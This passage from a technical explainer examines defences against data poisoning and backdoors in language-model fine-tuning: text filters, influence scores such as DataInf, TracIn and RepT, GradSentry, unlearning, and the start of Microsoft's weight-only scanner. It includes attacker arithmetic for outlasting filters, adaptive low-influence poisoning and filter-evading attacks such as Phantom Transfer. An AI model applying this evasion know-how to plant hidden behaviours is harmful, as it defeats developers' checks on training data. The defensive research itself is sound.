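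Deleting everything the filter flags removes 5% of the clean data, which may do little harm if the examples are interchangeable. It does more harm if the false positives are concentrated in one subject, because the model may then lose most of its training data on that subject. The defender can instead have someone read the flagged examples, which takes about 23 hours at thirty seconds each, compared with 430 hours for the whole dataset. This saves good data, but a reviewer who doesn't recognise the poison will put some of it back.

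### Why removing 90% may not be enough

Here, 25 poisoned examples remain. The language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues usually needed 50 to 90, but 20 were enough at a high learning rate.

An attacker who expects the filter can also plant more. If an attack works by number and needs n poisoned examples, the attacker has to plant about

n / (1 − true-positive rate)

If a filter removes 90% of poisoned examples, an attacker must plant ten times as many to have the same number left. If it removes 99%, the attacker must plant a hundred times as many. To have 90 left after a 90% filter, the attacker must plant 900, or 1.7% of a 52,000-example dataset. Planting more makes the attack easier to find by reading. A reviewer who can recognise the poison needs to read about 170 random examples for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 900, compared with about 620 if the attacker planted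 only 250. It is therefore worth reading a small random sample before filtering.

To stop attacks on code models, a filter has to catch even more of the poison. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack configuration succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. A filter that cut the poisoned share from 10% to 1% would have removed about nine-tenths of the poison without stopping those attacks.

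Running several filters in a row helps only to the extent that they miss different examples. If two filters each caught 90% of the 250 poisoned examples and made their mistakes independently, only two or three examples would get past both. In practice, an example that reads like ordinary text is likely to pass a word count, an embedding filter and a language-model judge.

### Three filters against an insider

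*Insider Training* assumes an attacker who can edit the training data or the grading and knows which defences the company uses. The defender knows the training's official purpose, which was to make Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B give shorter answers. The attacker secretly tried to make the model express fondness for either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

The researchers tested two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 10,000 example answers, all of them poisoned. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The dataset for this test had 500 prompts, a quarter or half of them poisoned, and the grader also favoured the attacker's subject.

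The team set the word-frequency filter to a false-positive rate of 5% and the embedding filter to 1%. As a control, they removed 10% of the examples at random. This table gives the share of poisoned examples each method removed, with the share of clean examples removed, if any, in brackets.

| Method | Supervised, turkeys | Supervised, UK | Reinforcement, turkeys (25% poisoned) | Reinforcement, UK (25% poisoned) | Reinforcement, UK (50% poisoned) |
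|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |
| Language-model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequencies | 2% | 6% | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
| Embedding neighbours | 16% | 7% | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

The best result came from the embedding filter in the turkey test, where it removed 68% of the poisoned prompts and 1% of the clean ones, leaving about 40 of the 125 poisoned prompts. The same filter caught only 6% of the poisoned prompts in the matching UK test. The choice of subject probably explains much of this difference. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the ordinary Alpaca prompts and the UK in 2.2%, and the poisoned turkey prompts formed a much tighter group in embedding space.

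None of the filters weakened the attack on supervised fine-tuning. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the model usually preferred the attacker's subject less often after filtering, but in the UK tests, removing prompts at random reduced this preference about as much. In one UK test, the judge and random removal each deleted 7% of the poisoned prompts, but the trained model preferred the UK in 14% of comparisons after the judge's filtering and 31% after random removal. Chance variation between training runs could easily produce this gap, and the researchers do not rule it out. The filters also had no effect on the biased grader, which kept rewarding the attacker's subject regardless of which prompts remained.

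### When the clean reference data does not match

Filters can also fail on clean data. *Insider Training* ran the two statistical filters, without recalibrating them, on a dataset of harmful requests of the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse.

| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate, word frequencies | Actual rate, embedding neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 11.2% | 7.6% |
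| 10% | 77.6% | 13.6% |

The filters were calibrated on general instruction data, where requests about weapons or fraud are unusual. At the 10% setting, the word-frequency filter would have deleted more than three-quarters of a sound safety dataset. A defender who has an older, trusted batch of data for the same task should calibrate the filter on that instead, and should check what share of the new dataset is flagged before deleting anything. If a filter set to 5% flags half the dataset, a poor match with the calibration data is a more likely explanation than an attack of that size.

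### Standard attacks and a subtle one

In tests by Draganov and colleagues, the results of filtering depended heavily on the attack. They first ran their filters on poisoned datasets based on earlier research. One contained a backdoor triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick". The word-frequency filter and the judge both caught every poisoned example, with false-positive rates of 0% and 6% respectively. Some of the judge's false positives were undesirable examples but lacked the trigger.

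The researchers also tested informed versions of the filters. The word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and the judge received a full description of the attack, including its target. Both caught all of the poison in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Adolf Hitler. In a dataset about Israeli dishes, the word-frequency filter caught none of the poison, while the judge caught all of it. The informed judge also removed all 1,035 examples of a reconstructed attack that hid information in ordinary-looking answers, and kept all 1,035 clean examples.

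The same filters failed against Phantom Transfer, whose training answers look ordinary. The researchers tested four subjects, and no filter caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples for any of them:

| Filter | Poisoned examples caught |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 4.3–5.4% |
| Judge | 0.1–1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% |

On clean data, the ordinary word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the ordinary judge flagged 7.8%, so the filters did little or no better than chance. The word filter mostly flagged formatting, such as the marks around computer code, while the informed judge flagged the few answers that were somewhat related to the subject.

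The researchers then fine-tuned four models on each filtered dataset and measured how often the models named the attacker's subject as their favourite. The average over all models and subjects was 56% after random removal of a tenth of the data, 48% after filtering by the informed judge, and 36% after paraphrasing. Models trained on clean data named the subject 0.25% of the time. Paraphrasing was the most effective of these defences, but its effect varied widely. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced mentions of Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24% but increased mentions of the UK from 36% to 52%.

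Spectral signatures and three other embedding methods also failed to stop the attack on GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers even trained a classifier on real poisoned examples for the same four subjects, examples an ordinary defender would not have. It stopped the attack for Joseph Stalin, the subject it recognised best, but attacks for the other three subjects still succeeded between 34% and 56% of the time.

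### How far the Phantom Transfer results reach

Apart from the backdoor tests and the mixing experiments, these datasets were wholly poisoned. This limits the conclusions in several ways.

The attack depends on the poisoned share of the data. If every example is poisoned, a filter that deletes some of them leaves that share at 100%, so it could help only by removing the most potent examples. The low detection rates are therefore better evidence that the filters work poorly than the high attack success rates after filtering.

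Clustering, isolation forest and spectral signatures also work by finding a minority that differs from the rest, so they have no clean majority for comparison when the whole dataset is poisoned. Draganov and colleagues also applied these methods to the output of a general-purpose embedding model. That model had never been trained on the poison, so it would not be expected to show the strong response that Tran, Li and Madry describe. The methods might do better on a mixed dataset with representations from the fine-tuned model, but the tests provide no evidence that they would.

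In one experiment, Draganov and colleagues tested the informed judge on mixed data by planting a backdoor version of the attack in half of a 50,000-example dataset. Neither the judge nor paraphrasing stopped it. All the datasets taught models to give short answers, so the results may not apply to longer answers. Wholly poisoned data is still a realistic danger for a firm that buys all its example answers from one supplier or generates them with one compromised model. Questioning the finished model exposed the simple version of the attack more reliably than the filters did.

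### Anomaly detectors on a small share of poison

A September 2026 test is closer to the usual situation, in which most of the data is clean. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied poison that makes a model reveal other contributors' training questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean mathematics examples and tried three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and rank examples by how unusual they are. They ran the detectors on the instructions, the answers or both together, and also had a language model rate the complete examples.

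The researchers summarise each result with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best of the ten configurations, a detector called CVDD applied to the answers alone, scored 0.378, with a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%. It flagged 2% of the data, including roughly 38 of the 100 poisoned examples and 65 clean ones. Half of the configurations found no poison. The judge found 4% of the poison, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

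CVDD's false-positive rate was only about 1.3%, so its result is more useful than the F1 score suggests. A defender could flag more of the data, which might catch more of the poison. But the 2% cut-off matched the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know, and about 60 poisoned examples still got through. Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 could have a large effect. With 50 poisoned examples in one model's training data, an attacker could recover 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

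A filter that flags inputs with high perplexity, meaning text that is hard for a language model to predict, can miss poison that is easier to predict than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter. With a false-positive rate of at most 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none where the trigger was based on meaning. The poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than the clean ones.

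A filter that flags answers with a high loss failed in the same way. After two passes of fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the model almost always predicted the poisoned answers better than the clean ones. Flagging the lowest losses would have worked far better here, but a defender can't know this in advance. Splitting the flags between the highest and lowest losses is a reasonable precaution, though it catches less poison than putting them all at the correct end.

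### Finding suspect words with a probe model

SCOUT looks for words that have an unusual effect on a model, even if they are common in the text. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, designed it mainly for classifiers, which assign a label to each text. It trains a small temporary model, called a probe, and works as follows:

1. Train the probe on a part of the suspect data in which every label is equally common.
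2. Take each example with the label that the attacker may be targeting, remove one word at a time, and record how much the probe's score for that label falls.
3. Average the effect of each word over all the examples that contain it.
4. Delete the examples with that label that contain any of the most influential words.
5. Discard the probe and train the real model on what remains.

For a word w in an example x, the effect is

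effect(w, x) = score for the label given x − score for the label given x without w

A word such as "fever" can look normal in a medical record and still have far too much influence on one diagnosis. When Afane and colleagues used "fever" as a trigger for diagnoses related to high blood pressure, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on one small model. A defence called SCOUT cut this to 31%, while ONION, an older defence that looks for words that do not fit their context, left it at 73%. When an attack inserted rare words into film reviews, SCOUT reduced the success rate on another small model from 100% to 8%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than one percentage point.

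SCOUT did worse when the trigger was a style. An attack that rewrote film reviews in biblical language still worked 67% of the time after SCOUT had filtered the data, down from 99%. A style is spread over many words, so removing one word changes little. Results were mixed for seven medical chatbots that an attacker had trained to recommend a particular clinic. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 23% for one chatbot, but only from 90% to 52% for the largest, which had a billion parameters.

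SCOUT increased training time by 19% to 32% for small classifiers on two medical datasets of short texts. Longer texts would take more time because the probe runs once for every word it removes. Afane and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% of the data, far more than many backdoors need, and did not test attackers who design their triggers to evade SCOUT.

The defender also has to choose which label to examine, which is easy for a spam filter with two labels and much harder for a chatbot that writes free text. Because SCOUT flags a fixed top percentage of words, it will flag some even in a clean dataset. In film reviews these could well include "excellent" and "superb", and deleting every positive review that contains them would remove some of the best training examples.

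## Can influence scores find the poisoned examples, and can their effect be removed?

Most of the filters described so far rely on an example's text, so they often miss poisoned text that looks ordinary. An influence score estimates how much an example changed the model. A defender who has the fine-tuning data and the model's weights can rank the dataset by this score, inspect the highest-scoring examples, and then try to remove their effect.

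### The influence function

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, repeat the fine-tune and see how the model changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 examples takes 10,000 fine-tunes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs only the already trained model.

Suppose training has reached the weights θ that make the average loss over n examples as low as possible. At that point the average gradient is zero. Now give example k a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

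average loss + ε × loss on example k

The lowest point shifts slightly, and at the new one

average gradient + ε × g = 0

where g is the gradient of the loss on example k. Differentiating this equation at ε = 0 shows how fast the weights move:

H × (dθ/dε) + g = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same push moves the weights less in directions where the loss curves more sharply, so the formula multiplies by the inverse of H.

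The defender wants to know the effect on behaviour, so the last step is to choose some test examples. If v is the average gradient of the loss on them, the chain rule gives

influence(k) = −vᵀH⁻¹g

Deleting the example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the test loss by about −influence(k)/n.

The meaning of an influence score's sign depends on the test examples. If they are clean, a poisoned example should have a positive score, because giving it more weight makes the model worse on the clean test examples. If they are samples of the unwanted behaviour, the poisoned example should have a negative score, because it makes that behaviour more likely. Some papers, such as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), reverse the sign of the whole formula, so a defender should check the convention before deleting the examples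 at one end of the list.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a large neural network. Koh and Liang found in experiments that approximate scores could still be useful there, but the theory does not guarantee it.

### Why nobody inverts the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every trainable weight. The LoRA adapter described earlier, with a rank of 32 on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, has 262,144 trainable weights, so its Hessian has 69 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 275 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. A model has many matrices, and the Hessian for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill about 256 million terabytes.

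Researchers therefore make three simplifications. They replace H with the average of g gᵀ over the training examples, which requires only ordinary gradients. They ignore interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. They also add a small number λ to the diagonal, because a matrix built from fewer examples than weights has no inverse. Even then, the number of operations in the exact calculation grows with the cube of the layer's size.

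### How DataInf avoids the inversion

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, added one more approximation. For each layer, the matrix to invert is an average over the n training examples, and they swap the order of the two operations:

(average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ average of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each matrix on the right comes from a single example, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives its inverse directly:

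(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) × [I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + gᵢ·gᵢ)]

Putting this into the influence function leaves only dot products between gradients:

score(k) = (1/λ) × [average over i of (v·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ) / (λ + gᵢ·gᵢ) − v·gₖ]

The total score is the sum over layers. The term v·gₖ compares the example's gradient with the test examples' gradient, and the average corrects for the contribution of other training examples in the same direction. Computing time is proportional to the number of examples and the number of trainable weights.

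Swapping the order of averaging and inverting introduces error. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 9 is 0.2, while the average of their inverses is about 0.56. Kwon and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the size of the layer, so the method suits small adapters better than full fine-tuning. On one dataset, with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, against 0.50 for a plain comparison of gradients.

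DataInf's main advantage is speed. For 4,500 training examples and a small language model, Kwon and colleagues needed 13 seconds with DataInf and 11,279 seconds (over three hours) with the exact formula. DataInf was about as good as the exact formula at finding examples with deliberately wrong labels.

Poisoned examples usually come in groups, which complicates all such scores. If an attacker plants many similar examples, deleting one changes little because the others teach the model the same thing. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a whole group can move the weights too far for the usual approximation to be accurate.

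DataInf's error may help here. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples have the same gradient and the rest point in unrelated directions. With very little damping (a small λ), the exact formula gives each of the 1,000 about a thousandth of the score it would have alone. DataInf lowers each score by at most a tenth, so the group stays near the top of the list.

### TracIn

TracIn follows the training process and does not need a Hessian at all. If a training step with learning rate η uses only example z, it changes the weights by −η times that example's gradient. To a first approximation, the loss on a test example then falls by

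η × (gradient on the test example · gradient on z)

Adding up these falls over every step that used z would give its influence. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, make this affordable by calculating the product only at saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z) = sum over checkpoints of η × (gradient on the test example · gradient on z)

A positive score here means that z made the test answer more likely.

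The ideal version assumes that each training step uses one example and plain gradient descent. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this unrealistic because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. Using only a few checkpoints reduces accuracy further, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The defender also needs to have saved the checkpoints during training, before there was any reason to suspect poison.

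### Scoring, checking and unlearning

Thota and Nilizadeh built a complete defence around DataInf for summarisation models. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the suspect dataset.
2. Score every training example against 1,000 clean documents, rank the examples by the absolute value of the score, and keep the top 20%.
3. Run four checks on these candidates and flag any example that fails at least one.
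4. Adjust the model to raise its loss on the flagged examples.

The first check compares the sentiment of the article with that of its summary and flags complete reversals. The second uses Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to find toxic summaries. The third scores how well the article supports the facts in the summary. The fourth looks for summaries that describe one demographic group much more negatively than another.

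The repair in step 4 is gradient-ascent unlearning, which reverses the ordinary training step:

new weights = old weights + α × (sum of the gradients on a batch of flagged examples)

Thota and Nilizadeh set α to 0.00001, half the learning rate they used for fine-tuning, and take at most 50 steps of 16 examples each.

Raising the loss is riskier than lowering it because a loss cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit as the model's probability for the flagged summary approaches zero. The weights may move so far that the model loses its ability to write. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore test the model on 500 clean documents every ten steps and restore the previous checkpoint if its ROUGE-1 score has fallen below 95% of the original value.

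Unlearning also teaches the model only what to avoid. For example, raising the loss on a cheerful summary of an earthquake makes that summary less likely, but it does not show the model a correct one. The model has to learn the correct behaviour from its base training and the clean examples.

### How much of the poison does it find?

Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six datasets of news, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers. They report that with a tenth of the data poisoned, precision ranged from 86% to 96% and recall from 84% to 94%, depending on the model and the attack.

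The reported recall figures make sense only as the share of poisoned *candidates* that the checks flag, not the share of all poisoned examples in the dataset. For the summarisation model BART-Large under the reversed-sentiment attack, the reported recall is 93%, but only 86% of the poisoned examples reach the top 20%. The checks examine only that top 20%, so they cannot find more than 86% of the poisoned examples. The same mismatch occurs for every model and attack in the results. Overall recall is therefore the product of the two shares, which in this case is 0.86 × 0.93, or about 80%.

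| Model and attack | Poison in the top 20% | Reported recall | Implied overall recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large, reversed sentiment | 86% | 93% | 80% | 95% |
| BART-Large, demographic bias | 78% | 88% | 69% | 90% |
| Vicuna-13B, reversed sentiment | 80% | 88% | 70% | 90% |
| Vicuna-13B, demographic bias | 71% | 84% | 60% | 86% |

In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 1,000 poisoned, the best case in this table leaves about 200 poisoned examples unflagged and the worst leaves about 400.

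The fixed 20% cut-off causes problems when the poisoning rate is very high or very low. If half the data is poisoned, the top 20% can hold at most 40% of the poison. If only 1% is poisoned, most candidates are clean. In the BART sentiment case, the checks flag about 42 of the 1,140 clean candidates, or 3.7%. With 100 poisoned examples in 10,000 and the same flagging rates, the defence would flag about 80 poisoned examples and 71 clean ones, and precision would fall from 95% to 53%.

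Ranking by absolute value also discards the sign of the score, so an example that greatly improves the model on clean documents ranks as high as one that greatly damages it. The checks then have to separate the two.

### How much do the scores add to the checks?

Each of the four checks corresponds to one of the four attacks in the experiments. The defence unlearns an example only if it fails a check, although Thota and Nilizadeh describe influence as a signal that works for any attack and the checks as secondary filters. Summaries that always leave out one company's scandals, or subtly recommend a product, could pass all four checks.

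Unlearning all the candidates without the checks would do considerable damage. In the BART sentiment case, only 860 of the 2,000 candidates are poisoned, so most of the unlearned examples would be clean.

Thota and Nilizadeh do not report how the checks perform alone, which would be useful to know because the checks need only the data. If the checks had the same error rates across the whole BART dataset as among the candidates, they would find 930 of the 1,000 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 330 clean ones. Adding the influence step would then raise precision from about 74% to 95% but lower recall from 93% to 80%.

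The better choice depends on how the defender plans to repair the model. A defender who plans to delete the flagged examples and re-run the fine-tune can usually tolerate losing 330 clean ones, and may do better without influence scores. Precision matters more for unlearning, because each clean example that is flagged pushes the model away from a good answer.

The scores depend on the 1,000 clean documents. For defenders who have none, Thota and Nilizadeh suggest treating low-influence training examples as clean. This is circular, because calculating influence already requires test documents. It also gives an attacker a reason to plant examples with low scores.

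### Unlearning compared with re-running the fine-tune

Thota and Nilizadeh measure repair by a recovery rate, the share of poisoned cases in which the model no longer shows the unwanted behaviour on new documents. They compared several methods with a tenth of the data poisoned:

| Method | Average recovery | Change in ROUGE-1 | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the fine-tune without the suspects | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |
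| DataInf, checks and unlearning | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 minutes |
| SISA (sharded training) | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 minutes |
| Pruning the neurons most active on suspect data | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 minutes |
| TracIn and unlearning | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 minutes |

The ROUGE loss from unlearning is negligible. The TracIn version also needed 40% more storage for checkpoints.

The 14 minutes for unlearning excludes another 14 minutes for computing the influence scores, so the whole defence takes 28. Re-running the fine-tune takes 18 minutes and needs the same scores to identify the suspects, for a total of 32. Unlearning saves four minutes, or about 13 cents at $2 per GPU-hour, but recovers 85% instead of 100%. The saving is uncertain, because Thota and Nilizadeh elsewhere estimate that unlearning about 1,000 examples takes 30 to 40 minutes.

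The paper says its defence makes repair four to six times faster, but the timings for smaller models do not support this. Even when a defender reuses the scores in later rounds of repair, each round takes 14 minutes instead of 18, so repair is never more than about 1.3 times faster.

For larger models, scoring takes about three hours, each round of unlearning takes about eight minutes, and re-running the fine-tune takes "several hours". Scoring and one round of unlearning therefore take a little over three hours. If the re-run takes four hours, scoring and re-running take about seven, a little over twice as long. They would take four times as long only if the re-run took more than nine hours. A defender who already has a list of suspect examples, perhaps from a supplier who admits to sending bad data, can skip scoring, and a round of unlearning then takes eight minutes instead of the several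 hours needed for a re-run.

The 100% recovery for re-running also needs explaining, because the list of suspects is incomplete. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that retraining can bring a planted trigger back when the defender has identified only some of the poison. In the BART sentiment example, removing the flagged examples leaves about 200 poisoned ones, or 2% of the data. That may be too little to matter for trigger-free poisoning that depends on its share of the data, but 200 examples could be plenty for a simple backdoor, such as the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo.

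Unlearning can also work less well when there is a lot of poison to remove. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers whose training data included wrong labels. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 images but not when removing 5,000. The results also varied considerably with the type of attack.

Unlearning is most useful to defenders who cannot retrain the model or would need weeks to do so. Most others would do better to retrain, even though it takes minutes or hours longer.

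### Attackers who keep influence low

An attacker who knows about the defence can plant lower-influence examples as well as high-influence ones. In one adaptive attack, Thota and Nilizadeh split the poison equally among examples with high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%.

The true fall in recall is probably larger. If two-thirds of the poison lies outside the top 20%, the checks examine at most a third of it. Finding 73.8% of that third would give an overall recall of about 25%.

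The share of the attack's effect that survives may be less than three-quarters, because examples with little influence should also change the model less. Reported recovery after this attack is 89.2%, slightly below the 90.5% for the ordinary attack. But Thota and Nilizadeh also summarise recovery under adaptive attacks as 78% to 82%, which is inconsistent with the 89.2% figure. Their separate test for finished models still detected every model poisoned in this way.

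Backdoor examples can avoid detection more simply, because influence scores depend on the chosen test examples and clean documents do not contain the trigger. A backdoor example can completely change the model's response to the trigger while barely changing its loss on clean text, and so receive a low score. A defender looking for a backdoor therefore needs a test example that shows the triggered behaviour.

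### When gradient scores fail even with the right example

Having such an example may still not be enough. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small amount of poison. They then took an unwanted answer from each model and ranked the training data by its influence on that answer. With about 5% of the data poisoned, a random ranking would put about five poisoned examples in the top 100. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

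| Method | Harmful answers: poison in the top 100 | Backdoor: poison in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| DataInf | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| TracIn | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% |

DataInf and TracIn did about as well as chance on the backdoor, and results were similar on the other two models. Almost all the examples that RepT, the researchers' own method, identified were poisoned.

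RepT uses the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token, instead of the gradients of the weights. For each training example, it takes the representation of the last token of the prompt, which describes what the model was responding to. It joins this to the gradient that shows how the representation of the first answer token should change, which describes how training pushed the model to begin its answer. RepT then ranks the examples by how closely these joined lists match the one for the unwanted answer. It can also indicate which words in a training example matter most.

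These results are hard to reconcile with DataInf's success in the summarisation tests. The size of the gradients may explain the difference. A summary that contradicts its article may remain hard to predict after fine-tuning, so its gradient and the absolute value of its score stay large. A backdoor answer is often easy to learn, and once the model predicts it almost perfectly, its gradient nearly vanishes and a score built on that gradient may be mostly noise. Neither study tests this explanation.

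RepT's near-perfect scores also come from an easy version of the problem, in which the defender already has an unwanted answer and the prompt that produced it. If every backdoor example contains the same phrase, a text search for the words in that prompt would also find those examples. RepT should be more useful when the poisoned examples share a meaning but not wording.

### Cheaper gradients for large datasets

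Storing a full gradient for every example is impractical for a large dataset, so several recent methods keep only a compressed one. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleLoRIF, which calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. It uses random projections to shrink each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 table, then stores an approximation of that table in 64 numbers. An example's influence score is the similarity between its compressed gradient and those of a set of unwanted answers.

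With a 600-million-parameter model, SimpleLoRIF processed 939,343 examples in 61 minutes on eight H100s. That is about eight GPU-hours, or $16 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Reddy and colleagues tested it on a hard case, in which models fine-tuned on insecure computer code began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 similar but secure ones for their influence on those harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%, so the Qwen result is too low to pick out individual examples with any confidence.

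They also removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a popular instruction dataset, and fine-tuned small models on the rest. A standard jailbreak, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, then succeeded 37% of the time on the Qwen model, down from 47.7%. When a language-model judge chose the same amount of data to remove, the rate was 47.3%. The test shows that gradients contain information that a judge misses. It does not measure how well they detect deliberate poisoning, because nobody had deliberately poisoned this dataset.

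A customer who cannot obtain gradients from a closed model's provider could score the dataset on an open model before uploading it. Reddy and colleagues calculated the scores on one small open model, and training on the filtered data also made Llama and Olmo models harder to jailbreak. The scores may not carry over to the closed model, however. In further tests on insecure code, Reddy and colleagues found that one model's gradients did not always match another model's harmful answers.

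### Gradients without a target

All these methods need either trusted documents or a sample of the bad behaviour. GradSentry, from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, needs neither. It examines the shape of each example's gradient in the model's output layer, before fine-tuning begins:

1. Calculate the gradient matrix for one example and take a part of it.
2. Find its 16 largest singular values, which measure how much of the gradient lies in each of 16 independent directions.
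3. Divide each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p / log 16.

The score is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model has to learn both the normal task and the planted response from a backdoor example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions. GradSentry flags examples that score above a threshold, which it sets at the gap between the two peaks in the distribution of scores.

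In tests on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, GradSentry caught every poisoned example, whether poison made up 1% or 90% of the data. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model. On one dataset, however, only a little over half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged 10.6% of a clean version of that dataset. It flagged less than 1% of the clean versions of the other three.

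Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own filter by adding harmless sentences to the prompts and keeping more of the correct answer before the planted text. The filter still caught everything. But every attack in the study, including this one, ended the answer with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, so a simple count of repeated phrases would also have exposed them. The tests do not show whether GradSentry would detect reversed summaries or the short, innocent-looking answers in Phantom Transfer.

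### Using the model's internal features

A defender who fears a particular trait can look for it directly inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery, by comparing the representations of text that shows the trait with those of text that does not. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared three ways of using such a direction, u, to rank training data:

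- A vector filter measures how far the representation of a training example points along u.
- Projection difference subtracts the same measurement for the answer that the model would have written itself. This shows whether the training answer would move the model towards the trait.
- Concept Influence puts u into the influence function in place of the loss on a test answer, and so estimates how much each example strengthens the trait.

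The researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and had a language model rate how malicious the new answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results. The two methods that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, where the training text resembles the behaviour it causes. On the arithmetic mistakes, which contain nothing openly malicious, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

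On the hardware that Kowal and colleagues used, scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence. An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds, and neither of the last two figures includes the preparation of the inverse Hessian. Scaled up to a dataset of 52,000 examples, the recent methods compare roughly as follows, though the studies used different hardware:

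| Method | What the defender must supply | Model size in the timing test | Estimated time for 52,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | Nothing beyond the data and a model | 7 billion | 17–43 minutes |
| SimpleLoRIF | Samples of the unwanted behaviour | 0.6 billion | 27 GPU-minutes |
| Vector filter | A direction for the feared trait | 7–8 billion | 49 minutes |
| Projection difference | A direction for the feared trait | 7–8 billion | 2 hours |
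| Concept Influence | A direction for the feared trait and a test prompt | 7–8 billion | 17 hours |

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a dataset of this size takes two to six GPU-hours. Concept Influence can therefore take several times as much compute as the fine-tune it examines, and a defender with only a vague suspicion might get more from using those hours for several trial fine-tunes, each without one supplier's data. The vector filter takes less compute than a single fine-tune and can run on the base model before any training, so a defender can use it routinely to check for a few traits that would do serious harm.

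## What can be found with the weights but without the training data?

A user who downloads a finished checkpoint has no training examples to screen or score. Most checks of the weights are instead meant to recover the trigger, or at least narrow down its subject. Some need only the suspect model, while others also need its base model or several clean models for comparison.

Attackers also sometimes hide ordinary malware in downloadable model files, and it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft describes conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence against this. Backdoor scans do not replace malware scanning, because they examine only what the model has learned.

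### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner that needs only the model files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often includes memorised training examples.
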